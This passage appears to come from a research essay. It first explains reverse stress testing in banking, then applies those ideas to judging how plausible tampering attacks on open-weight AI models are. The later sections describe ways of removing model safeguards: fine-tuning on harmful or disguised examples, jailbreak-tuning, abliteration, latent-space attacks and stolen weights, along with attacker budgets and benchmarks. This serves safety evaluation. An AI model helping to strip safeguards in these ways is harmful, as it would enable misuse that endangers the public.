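| Correlation | Worst loss within distance 3 | Distance at which the loss reaches 10 | Scenario at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.94 | 3.78 | (3.57, 2.86) |
| −0.5 | 5.20 | 5.77 | (5, 0) |

The change in correlation alters the failure scenario itself as well as its distance from the average, since x now has to cause the whole loss. If the factors are normally distributed, the chance of a joint shock at least as far from the average as the failure scenario is about 1 in 1,300 with a correlation of 0.5 and about 1 in 17 million with −0.5. These figures include equally distant shocks in every direction, even harmless ones, so they are not the probability that the bank fails.

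Correlations often shift in a crisis. Packham and Woebbeking (2019), in *A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress testing*, discuss the "London Whale", a portfolio of credit derivatives on which JPMorgan lost $6.2 billion in 2012, partly because positions meant to offset each other stopped moving together. For a hedged portfolio that loses 2x − y, when the correlation between x and y falls from 0.5 to −0.5, the distance to a loss of 10 shrinks from 5.77 to 3.78. Packham and Woebbeking therefore treat correlations as risk factors too, estimating how they have varied and searching for the most damaging change within a Mahalanobis limit.

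Traccucci and colleagues note that the same scenario looks plausible if the covariance matrix comes from a crisis and implausible if it comes from a calm period. Volatility matters as much as correlation. If both standard deviations in the example doubled, a loss of 10 would be only 1.89 from the average instead of 3.78. Traccucci and colleagues suggest estimating the matrix from a short period of crisis, such as the market turmoil of February 2018. But a few weeks of data can't determine the covariances of many factors. The matrix then has no inverse, so the distance formula can't be used. Statistical adjustments can make the matrix invertible, but they require further assumptions.

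### What supervisors ask of reverse stress tests

The Basel Committee's current guidelines allow a reverse stress test to start from any pre-defined adverse outcome, such as insolvency, illiquidity or a breach of regulatory ratios. Their definition does not mention probabilities or algorithms, so a bank can satisfy it through discussion among experts. For banks' own stress tests, the guidelines say reverse tests "can be useful" for identifying core vulnerabilities.

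The Committee's 2009 principles were firmer. They said a stress testing programme should determine which scenarios could threaten a bank's viability, and so "uncover hidden risks and interactions among risks" (quoted in Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull, 2026, *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*). Before the financial crisis, banks had mostly chosen mild scenarios. A reverse test starts by assuming that the bank has failed, so nobody can keep the losses small by choosing a mild scenario. A board can still reject the resulting scenario as too far-fetched, but it must do so knowing the scenario would destroy the bank.

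In 2026 the ECB ran its first reverse stress test on geopolitical risk, with 110 banks. According to Hurlin and colleagues, each bank had to identify geopolitical events that could lower its ratio of highest-quality capital by at least 3 percentage points, for example from 12% to 9%. Banks also had to assess the effects on their liquidity and funding. The ECB intended the exercise to inform its discussions with banks about governance and contingency planning, not to set capital requirements mechanically.

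The ECB published the results of its reverse stress test on 31 July (Banca d'Italia, *La BCE pubblica i risultati della prova di stress inversa*, 2026). Karaca (2026), in *ECB'den Avrupa bankalarına kritik uyarı*, reported that banks could construct scenarios involving war, cyberattacks and disrupted supply chains, but had important gaps in risk management and crisis planning. Some scenarios seem to have been narrow. Pielichata (2026), in *Crisis?*, reported that some banks concentrated mainly on tariffs and that the exercise failed to anticipate the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz.

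A bank that relies on judgement can stop at the first scenario that reaches the required loss. If tariffs are already in the news, the bank may choose a large enough tariff shock even if a more plausible event would cause the same loss. A formal reverse search is meant to prevent this by comparing all the failing scenarios its model can represent, but it can't find a danger that the model leaves out.

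### Why one failure scenario is not enough

Hurlin and colleagues turn the ECB's exercise into a formal search. Each scenario combines economic variables, such as interest rates and commodity prices, with a level of geopolitical risk, which they propose to measure with an index of newspaper reports on wars, terrorism and international tension. A set of equations converts the scenario into the probability that each borrower defaults and the share of each loan the bank would lose. Further equations convert these into the bank's losses and capital ratio.

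The search then finds the most likely scenario in which the ratio falls to a set threshold. Hurlin and colleagues call this the design point, a term from structural engineering for the most probable way a structure can fail. If the factors are normally distributed, the design point is the failing scenario with the smallest Mahalanobis distance.

The definition of failure needs care. Hurlin and colleagues present their threshold as equivalent to the ECB's 300 basis points, but their formula reduces the capital ratio by 3% of its value. A bank with a ratio of 12% would fail at 11.64% instead of 9%. The search would return a much milder scenario and make failure look more plausible than it is under the ECB's definition.

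Even with the right threshold, reporting a single scenario implies more precision than the method has. In the earlier example, the design point was (3.57, 2.86), at a distance of 3.78. The scenario (4.03, 1.93) also produces a loss of 10, at a distance of 4.04, and is 37% as likely. Hurlin and colleagues therefore also examine the design point's neighbourhood, meaning all failing scenarios within a chosen distance of it. This shows whether the bank's failure depends on an exact combination of shocks or happens across a range of similar ones.

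Searching near the design point cannot reveal a different kind of failure. Suppose the bank in the example also fails if x falls to −3.9. The most plausible such scenario is (−3.9, −1.95), at a distance of 3.9, and it is 63% as likely as the design point. It lies on the opposite side of the average, outside any small neighbourhood of the design point. Managers who knew only the design point might protect the bank against a rise in x and leave it exposed to a fall, just as a stress test with falling interest rates misses the danger of rising ones.

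To catch such cases, Hurlin and colleagues define a set of near-optimal scenarios. It contains every failing scenario that is almost as likely as the design point, however far away it is. If d* is the distance of the design point, a failing scenario s belongs to the set when

distance(s)² ≤ d*² + ε

The tester chooses ε. Under a normal distribution, every scenario in the set is at least e^(−ε/2) times as likely as the design point. With ε = 2, that is about 37% as likely, and both failures in the example are in the set. Several failing scenarios can also tie for the smallest distance. Traccucci and colleagues show that a portfolio with nonlinear losses can have one, two or infinitely many such scenarios.

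The near-optimal set usually contains infinitely many scenarios, and a bank's risk committee can discuss only a few, so Hurlin and colleagues reduce it in stages. They run the search from many starting points, because an algorithm can settle on a scenario that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. They also fix geopolitical risk at several levels, from mild to severe, and find the most plausible economic conditions that would cause failure at each. If failure under mild tension requires an implausible recession, for example, the committee learns that the economy alone is unlikely to make the bank fail.

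They then generate many variations on these scenarios and shortlist typically 5 to 12. The list starts with the design point, and each addition is the scenario that differs most from those already on it. For every scenario on the list, the bank reports the capital ratio, the plausibility and the factors that moved furthest from normal.

Starting the search from many points makes it less likely to miss the closest failure, but does not rule that out. The smallest distance found is therefore an upper limit on the true distance to failure, just as a search over prompts gives only a lower bound on how harmful a model can be. Hurlin and colleagues have not yet applied their method to a real portfolio, so they cannot say how severe the design point would be for an actual bank.

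### When the tail does not follow the bulk of the data

The main objection to both searches is that analysts judge extreme scenarios using variances and correlations estimated largely from ordinary periods, because extreme periods are rare. If the factors behave differently in extreme periods, the results can be wrong about how often extreme shocks occur and which shocks occur together.

The first error affects probabilities. In an appendix, Hurlin and colleagues replace the normal distribution with a Student t distribution, which makes extreme shocks more common. If the matrix Σ is unchanged, the design point stays the same because both distributions rank scenarios by Mahalanobis distance, but its probability can change greatly. The next table uses their formulas to show the chance of a joint shock at least as far from the average as the design point in the example with a loss of 10. The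 Student t distribution has six degrees of freedom and the same covariances as the normal one.

| Correlation | Distance | Normal | Student t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.78 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 96 |
| −0.5 | 5.77 | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 813 |

Traccucci and colleagues say that distributions such as the Student t typically fit past returns better than the normal does. If so, the normal column makes both failures look far too unlikely. The probability also depends on the number of factors. Adding eight more normal factors that had no effect on the loss would leave the distance at 3.78 but raise the chance in the first row from 1 in 1,300 to about 1 in 6. The distance is useful for ranking scenarios within one model, but the probability attached to it is a poor guide to how likely the bank is to fail.

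The second error affects the scenarios, and a fatter-tailed elliptical distribution does not correct it. In *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (June 2026), Deo argues that a model can match the distribution of each factor and the correlations between them, yet still produce large losses through the wrong combinations of shocks.

A common model of this kind is the Gaussian copula, which gives each factor its own distribution but links the factors as a normal distribution would. Unless two factors are perfectly correlated, their most extreme values rarely coincide in this model, but in a real crisis they may coincide often. Deo tested the model on a simulated reinsurance market with 30 firms exposed to 10 sources of loss. The threshold was a total loss that the true model exceeds 0.1% of the time, or about 100 times in 100,000 draws. None of 100,000 draws from the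 Gaussian copula exceeded it, even though Deo had given the copula the correct distribution for each factor.

Deo's alternative comes from large deviations theory, which studies how quickly the probabilities of rare events shrink as the events become more extreme. For a high loss threshold u, the theory gives approximately

P(loss > u) ≈ e^(−κ × t(u))

Here t(u) grows with the threshold, and each combination of shocks has a rate that determines how quickly it becomes rare. The constant κ is the lowest rate among the combinations that cause the loss. As the threshold rises, combinations with higher rates become rare much faster, until nearly all large losses come from the ones with the lowest rate. Deo calls a scenario plausible if it lies close to these combinations.

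This is still a reverse search, since it fixes a loss and finds the most likely way for it to occur. If the factors are normally distributed, the rate is proportional to the squared Mahalanobis distance, and the result matches the design point. For other distributions, the result can be a different combination of factors, because it depends on the tail behaviour rather than the overall covariances.

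Deo also gives a method for generating such scenarios from limited data. It multiplies each observation's largest factor by a chosen number and its smaller factors by less. With a multiplier of 2, for instance, the observation (3, 1) becomes (6, 1.41). The method then keeps the scaled observations whose losses exceed the threshold. In theory, this makes large losses more frequent while preserving the combinations of factors that most often cause them.

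In the simulations, which used 250 to 1,000 observations, Deo's method came closer to the true distribution of large losses than the Gaussian copula did. It also reproduced how many firms were in trouble and how concentrated the losses were. The results are encouraging, but Deo generated the data from a model that satisfies the method's assumptions. The theory requires the tail to keep a regular pattern beyond the observed data, so an event that changes how the factors interact could make the method inaccurate. The theory also assumes that the probability of extreme values of each factor falls faster than a power law. This excludes factors that individually follow a Student t distribution, which may be a serious restriction for financial returns.

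### Both searches need a probability distribution

A forward search requires knowing which scenarios fall within the plausibility limit, and a reverse search requires knowing which failing scenario is the most plausible. Breuer and colleagues get this information from a covariance matrix, and Deo gets it from a sample of past shocks. Evaluators have nothing comparable for tampering attacks. Fine-tuning steps have no natural variance, and there is no stable record for estimating how an attacker's computing budget varies with the choice of training data, so the Mahalanobis distance of an attack is undefined.

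A reverse search can, however, work from a ranking of scenarios by plausibility instead of a full distribution. In the comparison between the normal and Student t distributions, the probabilities differed by a factor of thousands, but the ranking of scenarios was the same, so the design point did not change. An evaluator who could defend a ranking of tampering attacks from most to least plausible could look for the most plausible attack that breaks a model's safety behaviour, even without knowing how likely that attack is.

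## Judging whether a tampering attack is plausible

Ranking tampering attacks by how often people have used each one would mislead an evaluator, because attackers, unlike the recessions in financial stress tests, adapt to defences.

### Why past attacks are a poor guide

The chance of a particular attack depends heavily on how well the model resists other attacks. Suppose that 95 of 100 recorded attacks on open-weight models used light fine-tuning and five edited the weights directly. If a developer then builds a model that withstands light fine-tuning, the share of direct editing won't stay at 5%, since most attackers chose fine-tuning only because it worked. Bank stress tests largely avoid this problem, because the amount of capital one bank holds barely affects the chance of a recession.

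Attackers also skip tampering when they don't need it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) describes the nonprofit SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks. If nobody tampers with such a model, that isn't evidence that it would resist tampering.

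Attacks become easier once somebody has found them. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) gives an input-space example in which a jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and took about 15 minutes to use. With tampering, people can share the altered model as well as the method. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and re-release it, after which ordinary users only have to download it. If each of 1,000 capable teams independently had a 1 in 200 chance of doing this, the chance of at least one doing it would be 1 − 0.995^1000, or more than 99%.

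A released model is also exposed to attack for much longer than the few years a bank stress test covers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the loss of control over a released model as permanent. An attack with a 5% chance of happening in any one year has a 40% chance within ten years, and attackers can use methods developed long after the model's release.

The available records lag behind events because arrests reflect conduct from months or years earlier. According to *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on a benchmark by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation's incident tracker holds more than 30 cases in which AI helped with a real plot or attack. The tracker covers help from AI in general rather than tampering specifically. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety.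 This is slightly too strong, since a long period without such misuse would be some evidence, but the most capable open-weight models have only been available for a short time.

### What can stand in for a probability

Threat modelling is the part of risk analysis that deals with deliberate attackers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that organisations without good data often replace probabilities with categories or ratings. They still have to justify the category or rating they give an attack. For tampering, the best available justification is how much access to the model, skill, computing power, data and time the attack requires.

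We can use these demands to rank some attacks without assigning probabilities. If attack A demands no more than attack B on every item, then everyone who could carry out B could also carry out A, so at least as many people could carry out A. For example, a $50 attack that takes a day ranks above a $50,000 attack that takes a month if both use the same public data and the first needs no more skill or access.

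Many pairs of attacks have no clear order of difficulty. One attack might need $50,000 of computing but no specialist data, while another needs $500 and data that only a trained biologist could assemble. To compare them, an evaluator has to consider what kinds of attacker exist. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing each attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The tiers for money divide at $1,000, $50,000, $1 million and $10 million, and those for time at a day, a week, a month and six months. Zhang's example of a small extremist cell, which scores low on money and infrastructure but high on knowledge and time, would not fit on a single scale from "weak" to "strong".

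Analysts can disagree about what an attack requires even when they use defined tiers. Zhang puts people who can change a model's weights in the fourth of five tiers of technical sophistication. Tse and colleagues put fine-tuning with public tools in the second of their four types of attacker, among "skilled developers" with a single computing node. Their placement seems better for small models, which many people have already fine-tuned. The answer is different for the largest open-weight models, which take substantial computing power and expertise to run, let alone retrain. *Guardrails Under Test* treats size as only a logistical barrier, which disappears once somebody with enough hardware hosts a model stripped of its safeguards for others to use.

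Zhang's taxonomy leaves out motive, which matters because most people who could tamper with a model have no wish to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that highly motivated malicious actors are the concern. *Guardrails Under Test* accepts the sceptics' argument that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, simple and adaptable technology, but argues that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on private hardware is all three. This argument is more persuasive about using a stripped model than about making one. The maker may be a hobbyist who dislikes refusals, so an evaluator should judge the maker's motive separately from the user's.

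Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can accidentally weaken a model's safety behaviour. This makes ordinary fine-tuning one of the most plausible tampering scenarios, and a test that covers only malicious training would miss it.

An attacker's alternatives also limit how much it makes sense to spend on tampering. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes a defence that locks a small, safety-critical part of a model, and tests it only against low-budget fine-tuning. It argues that an attacker with far more resources could train or repurpose a separate harmful model, so protecting this one would matter less. The cost of that alternative is a reasonable upper limit on the attack budget, but there is a wide range between it and the low budgets tested. The tests also exclude attacks that remove or replace the locked part, on the grounds that these cost much more than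 ordinary fine-tuning. However, an attacker would weigh that cost against the value of the stripped model, and might well find it worth paying.

### One attack in three settings

If a model's weights are open, an attacker can fine-tune it for thousands of steps on openly harmful examples until it stops refusing. This attack is routine and requires nobody's permission, and Casper and colleagues estimate that it costs perhaps tens of dollars.

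The same attack is much harder for a customer of a fine-tuning service, because the provider can screen the examples and close the account. A small set of disguised examples is a more plausible attack for such a customer.

If nobody outside the company can fine-tune a closed model, an attacker first has to steal its weights. Zhang summarises a five-level scale of potential thieves from the research organisation RAND. The second level is a single skilled person with a few weeks and up to $10,000, the third covers criminal syndicates and insiders, and the fifth covers top-priority operations by the most capable state institutions. In a safety policy that Zhang quotes, Google DeepMind argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with chemical or biological weapons have low to medium resources, and are unlikely to be a serious threat even at RAND's third level. But the thief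 and the eventual user can be different people. If a thief publishes the weights, the model becomes an open-weight model that its developer never prepared for release.

| Attack | Open weights | Fine-tuning service | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a few disguised examples | Routine, though disguise is pointless | Plausible | Remote |
| Thousands of steps on openly harmful examples | Routine | Unlikely if the provider screens data | Remote |
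| Changing activations while the model runs | Routine for skilled users | Impossible for a customer | Remote |

The last column is the same throughout because the theft makes each scenario remote. Assuming a weaker attack after the theft would make the scenario only slightly more plausible. Suppose theft has a 1% chance, and a thief would have a 95% chance of going on to fine-tune the model heavily. The whole scenario then has a 0.95% chance. Assuming lighter fine-tuning could raise this to 1% at most, but it would make the test far milder. Anyone able to steal the weights of a leading model can probably afford to retrain it, so the test should assume a strong attack even though the scenario is unlikely.

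### How financial regulators handle deliberate attackers

Bank supervisors also have to plan for deliberate attacks. In the UK, the phrase "severe but plausible" applies to cyberattacks and other disruptions as well as to recessions. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, requires firms to set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the most disruption the firm could accept, such as the longest time customers could be unable to make payments. Firms then test whether they could stay within that limit.

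The PRA does not expect firms "to devote too much time" to the relative probability of incidents, because the tolerance assumes that a disruption has already happened. It suggests making a scenario more severe by removing more resources or removing them for longer. Firms do not have to be able to cope with circumstances "beyond severe or implausible", but they should still test some scenarios that they expect to fail, so that managers know where the limits are.

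The starting assumption applies well to open-weight models, since attackers are certain to have the weights. The PRA's approach is less helpful for deciding which attacks are plausible. The PRA suggests that firms look at past incidents and near misses, including those in other sectors and countries, and leaves the rest to judgement.

Penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break into a firm's systems, tie the scenario more closely to evidence. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* (2024) describes the UK scheme for banks. The regulator and the bank first agree which services and systems to test. An independent company then profiles attackers who could reasonably be expected to target the bank, supports each profile with evidence, and writes scenarios based on the profiles. Once the regulator agrees to the scenarios, another company carries them out,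 normally on the bank's live systems.

Some scenarios give the testers privileged access inside the network, as if they were dishonest employees. The Bank of England says these scenarios are valuable because defences may be weaker inside the network than at its edge. Tampering tests have a similar rationale, since they start with an attacker who has already got past every control on prompts and accounts.

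The EU scheme, TIBER-EU, works in much the same way. The ECB (2025) asks for scenarios that vary in attacker and techniques, and for at least one "flag" (an objective the testers must try to reach) in each system. According to a separate ECB guide (2025), TIBER-EU is not legally binding, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act is. That law requires the largest banks to run threat-led tests at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

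Real attackers may prepare for months, without legal or ethical limits, while the testers in both schemes work to a timetable. The ECB allows roughly four to six weeks for gathering intelligence and writing scenarios. To make the attack more realistic despite this limit, the ECB has the bank give the intelligence company information that a real attacker would have had to discover, such as an overview of the systems and details of recent attacks.

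Evaluators of AI models often have less time than real attackers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attackers can work on an open-weight model for years. By the same logic as TIBER-EU, a developer could compensate by giving evaluators its own training tools, details of how it trained the model to refuse requests, or more computing power than a typical attacker has. A test attack that looks too well equipped for the assumed attacker may then fairly represent an attacker with fewer resources but more time.

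Threat intelligence itself transfers less easily, because intruders in a bank's network leave traces, while someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home leaves none unless they publish the result. The nearest equivalent is to study the published copies. An evaluator could record how soon after each release a version without its safeguards appeared, how large the model was and which kind of method its maker used. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that people have removed the safeguards from large open-weight systems within days of release, which is good evidence for treating that attack as routine.

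### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The study by Wallace and colleagues is the fullest attempt so far to test an open-weight model against a stated attacker before release. They assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, which falls in the second-highest of Zhang's five funding tiers. They simulated two kinds of malicious training. In the first, they removed refusals by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. In the second, they also tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

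Wallace and colleagues needed only mild adjustments to the training settings to bring the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero while keeping its general ability. For biology, they trained the model further with a web browser and a mix of public and internal datasets. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, security puzzles whose answer is a hidden string of text.

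They compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by other means. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

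The tampered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On a set of outside biology tests, it performed about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Cybersecurity training made little difference. The model scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test, and no model completed a simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, and Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to that decision.

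The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstated gpt-oss's relative risk, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same malicious training. That strengthens their conclusion that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already obtain. The conclusion about absolute risk depends more on whether the simulated attack was strong enough. The attack used OpenAI's own training system and the browsing data behind one of its products, which most outsiders could not match. But it was limited by fairly small specialist datasets and basic tools, and nobody tried restoring the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

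Whether an attack is plausible also depends on how many attempts the attacker could reasonably make. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level security challenges. They considered this feasible for a well-resourced group privately searching public code for weaknesses, but thought it would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

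METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods under a nondisclosure agreement. It made 17 recommendations, including that OpenAI clarify how much computing power, expertise and data it assumed low-resource attackers would have. OpenAI adopted nine and described its assumed attacker in the published paper. METR also noted a case outside the study's scope, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the weights. This scenario seems at least as plausible as a criminal group with millions of dollars to spend, because the start-up need not intend any harm. METR's other remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the scores that would count as High capability, so outsiders could not tell how close the model came.

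OpenAI assumed that an attacker would remove the model's refusals, and specialised training did not bring the model to the threshold even with a generous budget. OpenAI therefore never had to decide how plausible its attacker was. If the model had crossed the threshold, the decision would have depended on whether anyone with those resources was likely to try.

### Tests of open-weight models since gpt-oss

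Few developers seem to have followed the example. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release. *Guardrails Under Test* likewise says that no major lab that publishes open weights has shown whether its newest models resist having their safeguards removed.

The tests published so far in 2026 mostly assume an attacker with less access than the model's release provides. Struppek and colleagues used only DeepSeek's official online service, and SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 with whatever safeguards it came with. *Guardrails Under Test* describes how AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, jointly tested the version of Kimi K3 hosted by its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI. That version's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Moonshot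 published the weights on 27 July, eleven days after it began offering the model online.

These tests are still useful for judging plausibility. If a prompt already defeats a model's refusals, few attackers will bother to retrain the model, and tampering is dangerous mainly because it can add capabilities. But the tests cannot show what would happen if Moonshot or DeepSeek improved their models' refusals, which would give attackers a reason to modify the weights.

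Z.ai released GLM-5.3 more cautiously, according to the framework it wrote with the organisation Concordia AI. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, wider access followed, and Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The framework doesn't describe the attacks the partners tried, but it recommends simulated tampering before any open-weight release and says developers should judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from it.

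### What official bodies ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to asking for attack scenarios. Touzet and colleagues report that it calls on signatories to model systemic risks. They define this modelling as tracing the path from a source of danger to a harm and estimating how likely and how serious that harm is. The Code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models, but Charnock and colleagues observe that it does not specify what this means, beyond saying that it may be best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

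Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each of these standards. Evaluators at the lowest level can only send prompts and read the responses. The middle level adds limited access to the model's internals, such as its embeddings or activations, which would allow some latent-space attacks. Only the highest level includes full access and the ability to fine-tune. They suggest that the lowest level might suit minor updates or models that pose little systemic risk. For an open-weight release, however, any level below the highest would give evaluators less access than every attacker will have.

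The UK AISI's account of open-weight release assumes that people can remove safeguards, which implies that a realistic test has to include tampering. US efforts have focused elsewhere. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with the major laboratories to test models before release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. As of August 2026, the White House's voluntary review framework covered certain closed models but not open ones, according to The Next Web. That excludes the models that are easiest to tamper with.

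Developers' own policies vary in how clearly they describe attackers. Zhang examined twelve and found that some describe no attacker at all, while others use labels such as "well-resourced" without defining them. The AI company Magic was unusually specific in one case, describing the attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published such descriptions, although they have the least control over who uses their models.

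### A scenario written out in full

Suppose a developer is about to release the weights of a large model it has trained to refuse harmful requests. In the scenario, three people remove the refusals within a month of release, spending up to $50,000, and publish the altered model for anyone to download. The table gives a reason for each assumption.

| Element | Assumption | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Full weights on the group's own or rented machines | The release gives everyone this access |
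| Motive | To offer the public a capable model that does not refuse | People have published "uncensored" versions of many open models, as Wallace and colleagues note. A badly damaged copy would attract few users |
| Skill | Able to use public tools for fine-tuning and editing weights, but not to invent new methods | Tse and colleagues attribute these skills to ordinary skilled developers |
| Computing power | Up to $50,000 | This is the top of Zhang's second tier. A single run may cost far less, so the group can afford a large model and many failed attempts |
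| Data | Public or easily produced examples, with no specialist material | Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training. Specialist data would matter more for teaching new abilities |
| Time | One month | The group has no deadline, but *Guardrails Under Test* reports that others have stripped large models within days |
| Method | Whichever of several known methods works best on this model | Attackers who fail with one method will try another |

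The assumptions about access and motive have the most support, because they describe things that have already happened with other models. The budget and time limit are judgement calls, so an evaluator should check whether doubling either changes the result. The assumption about method creates the most work, because the evaluator has to try more than one kind of fine-tuning to represent a group that keeps going after its first failure.

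Changing the attacker's resources produces a milder and a more severe scenario. In the milder one, a hobbyist spends a weekend and $200 on one public method. In the more severe one, a professional team has the seven-figure budget and specialist data that Wallace and colleagues assumed. From the hobbyist to the group of three to the professional team, each scenario demands at least as much as the last in every respect, so we can rank them by feasibility without estimating probabilities. Plausibility also depends on motive. If the hobbyist's attack already removes the refusals, the group of three has no reason to spend $50,000 on removing them, and the professional team would spend its money only to make the model more capable.

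## Setting the strength of a tampering attack

Before an evaluator can test a scenario such as "three people with $50,000 and a month", someone has to translate it into an attack budget that specifies the number of training steps, the set of examples and the number of attempts. Papers on tampering often report only one of these, usually the number of steps, as though it measured the strength of the whole attack.

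### What goes into an attack budget

Each step of fine-tuning shows the model a batch of examples and adjusts the weights to make the desired responses more likely. The batch size sets how many examples the model sees per step, and the learning rate sets how far the weights move. The attacker also decides how many different examples to collect, what share of them should be harmful, and whether to retrain all the weights or only a small set of added ones, a method called LoRA that takes less compute. Latent-space attacks are instead limited by how large a perturbation the attacker may make to the activations and how long an optimiser may search for a good one. There is no agreed way to convert the size of a perturbation into an equivalent number of fine-tuning steps.

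Even among fine-tuning attacks, the ranking depends on the unit. O'Brien and colleagues listed the largest figures reported in earlier papers for attacks on models' dual-use biology safeguards. The list includes work by Deeb and Roger and by Łucki and colleagues (2024), as well as *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), in which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced a defence called TAR. The last column is steps times batch size, which is the number of examples the model processed, counting repeats.

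| Paper | Steps | Different examples | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Deeb and Roger | 1,570 | 628 | 6,280 |
| *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* | 1,000 | 50,000 | 64,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 500 | 54,258 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 |

Among the four earlier papers, Łucki and colleagues ran the most steps but processed the fewest examples, because they trained on one at a time. Tamirisa and colleagues ran the fewest steps and used the most different examples. Only the attack by O'Brien and colleagues is the largest in every column. (The maximum figures for one paper may come from different experiments, so the last column is an upper limit.)

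The content of the examples matters as well as their number. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) fine-tuned models on three harmful datasets and then tested them on several sets of harmful requests. For the baseline model, with no special defence, the attack success rates on one set, AdvBench, were 56%, 70% and 76%. On another, BeaverTails, the same three datasets gave 39%, 30% and 25%, reversing the order. Which dataset makes the stronger attack therefore depends on which requests the evaluator uses to test the model. With the paper's own defence, PATCHER, the success rate on AdvBench ranged from 18% to 71%, depending on the dataset.

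More training doesn't always make an attack stronger. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tracked the harmfulness of defended models during fine-tuning. In one run on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, the harmfulness score peaked at 0.363 and fell to 0.241 by the final step. Accuracy on general tests fell from 0.455 to 0.255 over the whole run, so the later training seems to have damaged the model more than it helped the attacker.

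Some tampering involves no training, so a scale of training steps would count it as zero. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tests TAR and a second defence, SEAM, against abliteration, which edits a model's weights directly to suppress refusals. The developers of both defences had assumed that an attacker would need to fine-tune. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise calls resistance to fine-tuning an incomplete notion of tamper resistance.

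The last part of the budget is the number of configurations the attacker tries. If one configuration in 20 breaks a model, an attacker choosing at random has a 5% chance of breaking it in one try, a 40% chance in ten tries, and an 87% chance in 40. An evaluator who runs only one attack with default settings, even a long one, is assuming that the attacker gives up after one try.

### TamperBench's search for the worst settings

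Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench so that results would depend less on one researcher's choice of settings. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences.

Each model underwent nine attacks. Two trained it on harmless text to imitate accidental damage, one by retraining all the weights and the other with LoRA. Two more used the same two methods on harmful examples, and a fifth used harmful examples in French. Three were forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful examples framed like jailbreaks. The ninth was a latent-space attack on the input embeddings.

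For each fine-tuning attack on each model, a search program ran 40 trials and used earlier results to choose the next settings. It varied the learning rate over a thousandfold range, the limit on training steps from 16 to 1,024, and the format of the prompts, while the number of training examples stayed at 1,350. That makes 320 trials per model and 6,720 in all. The embedding attack ran at only one setting, because a single run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run.

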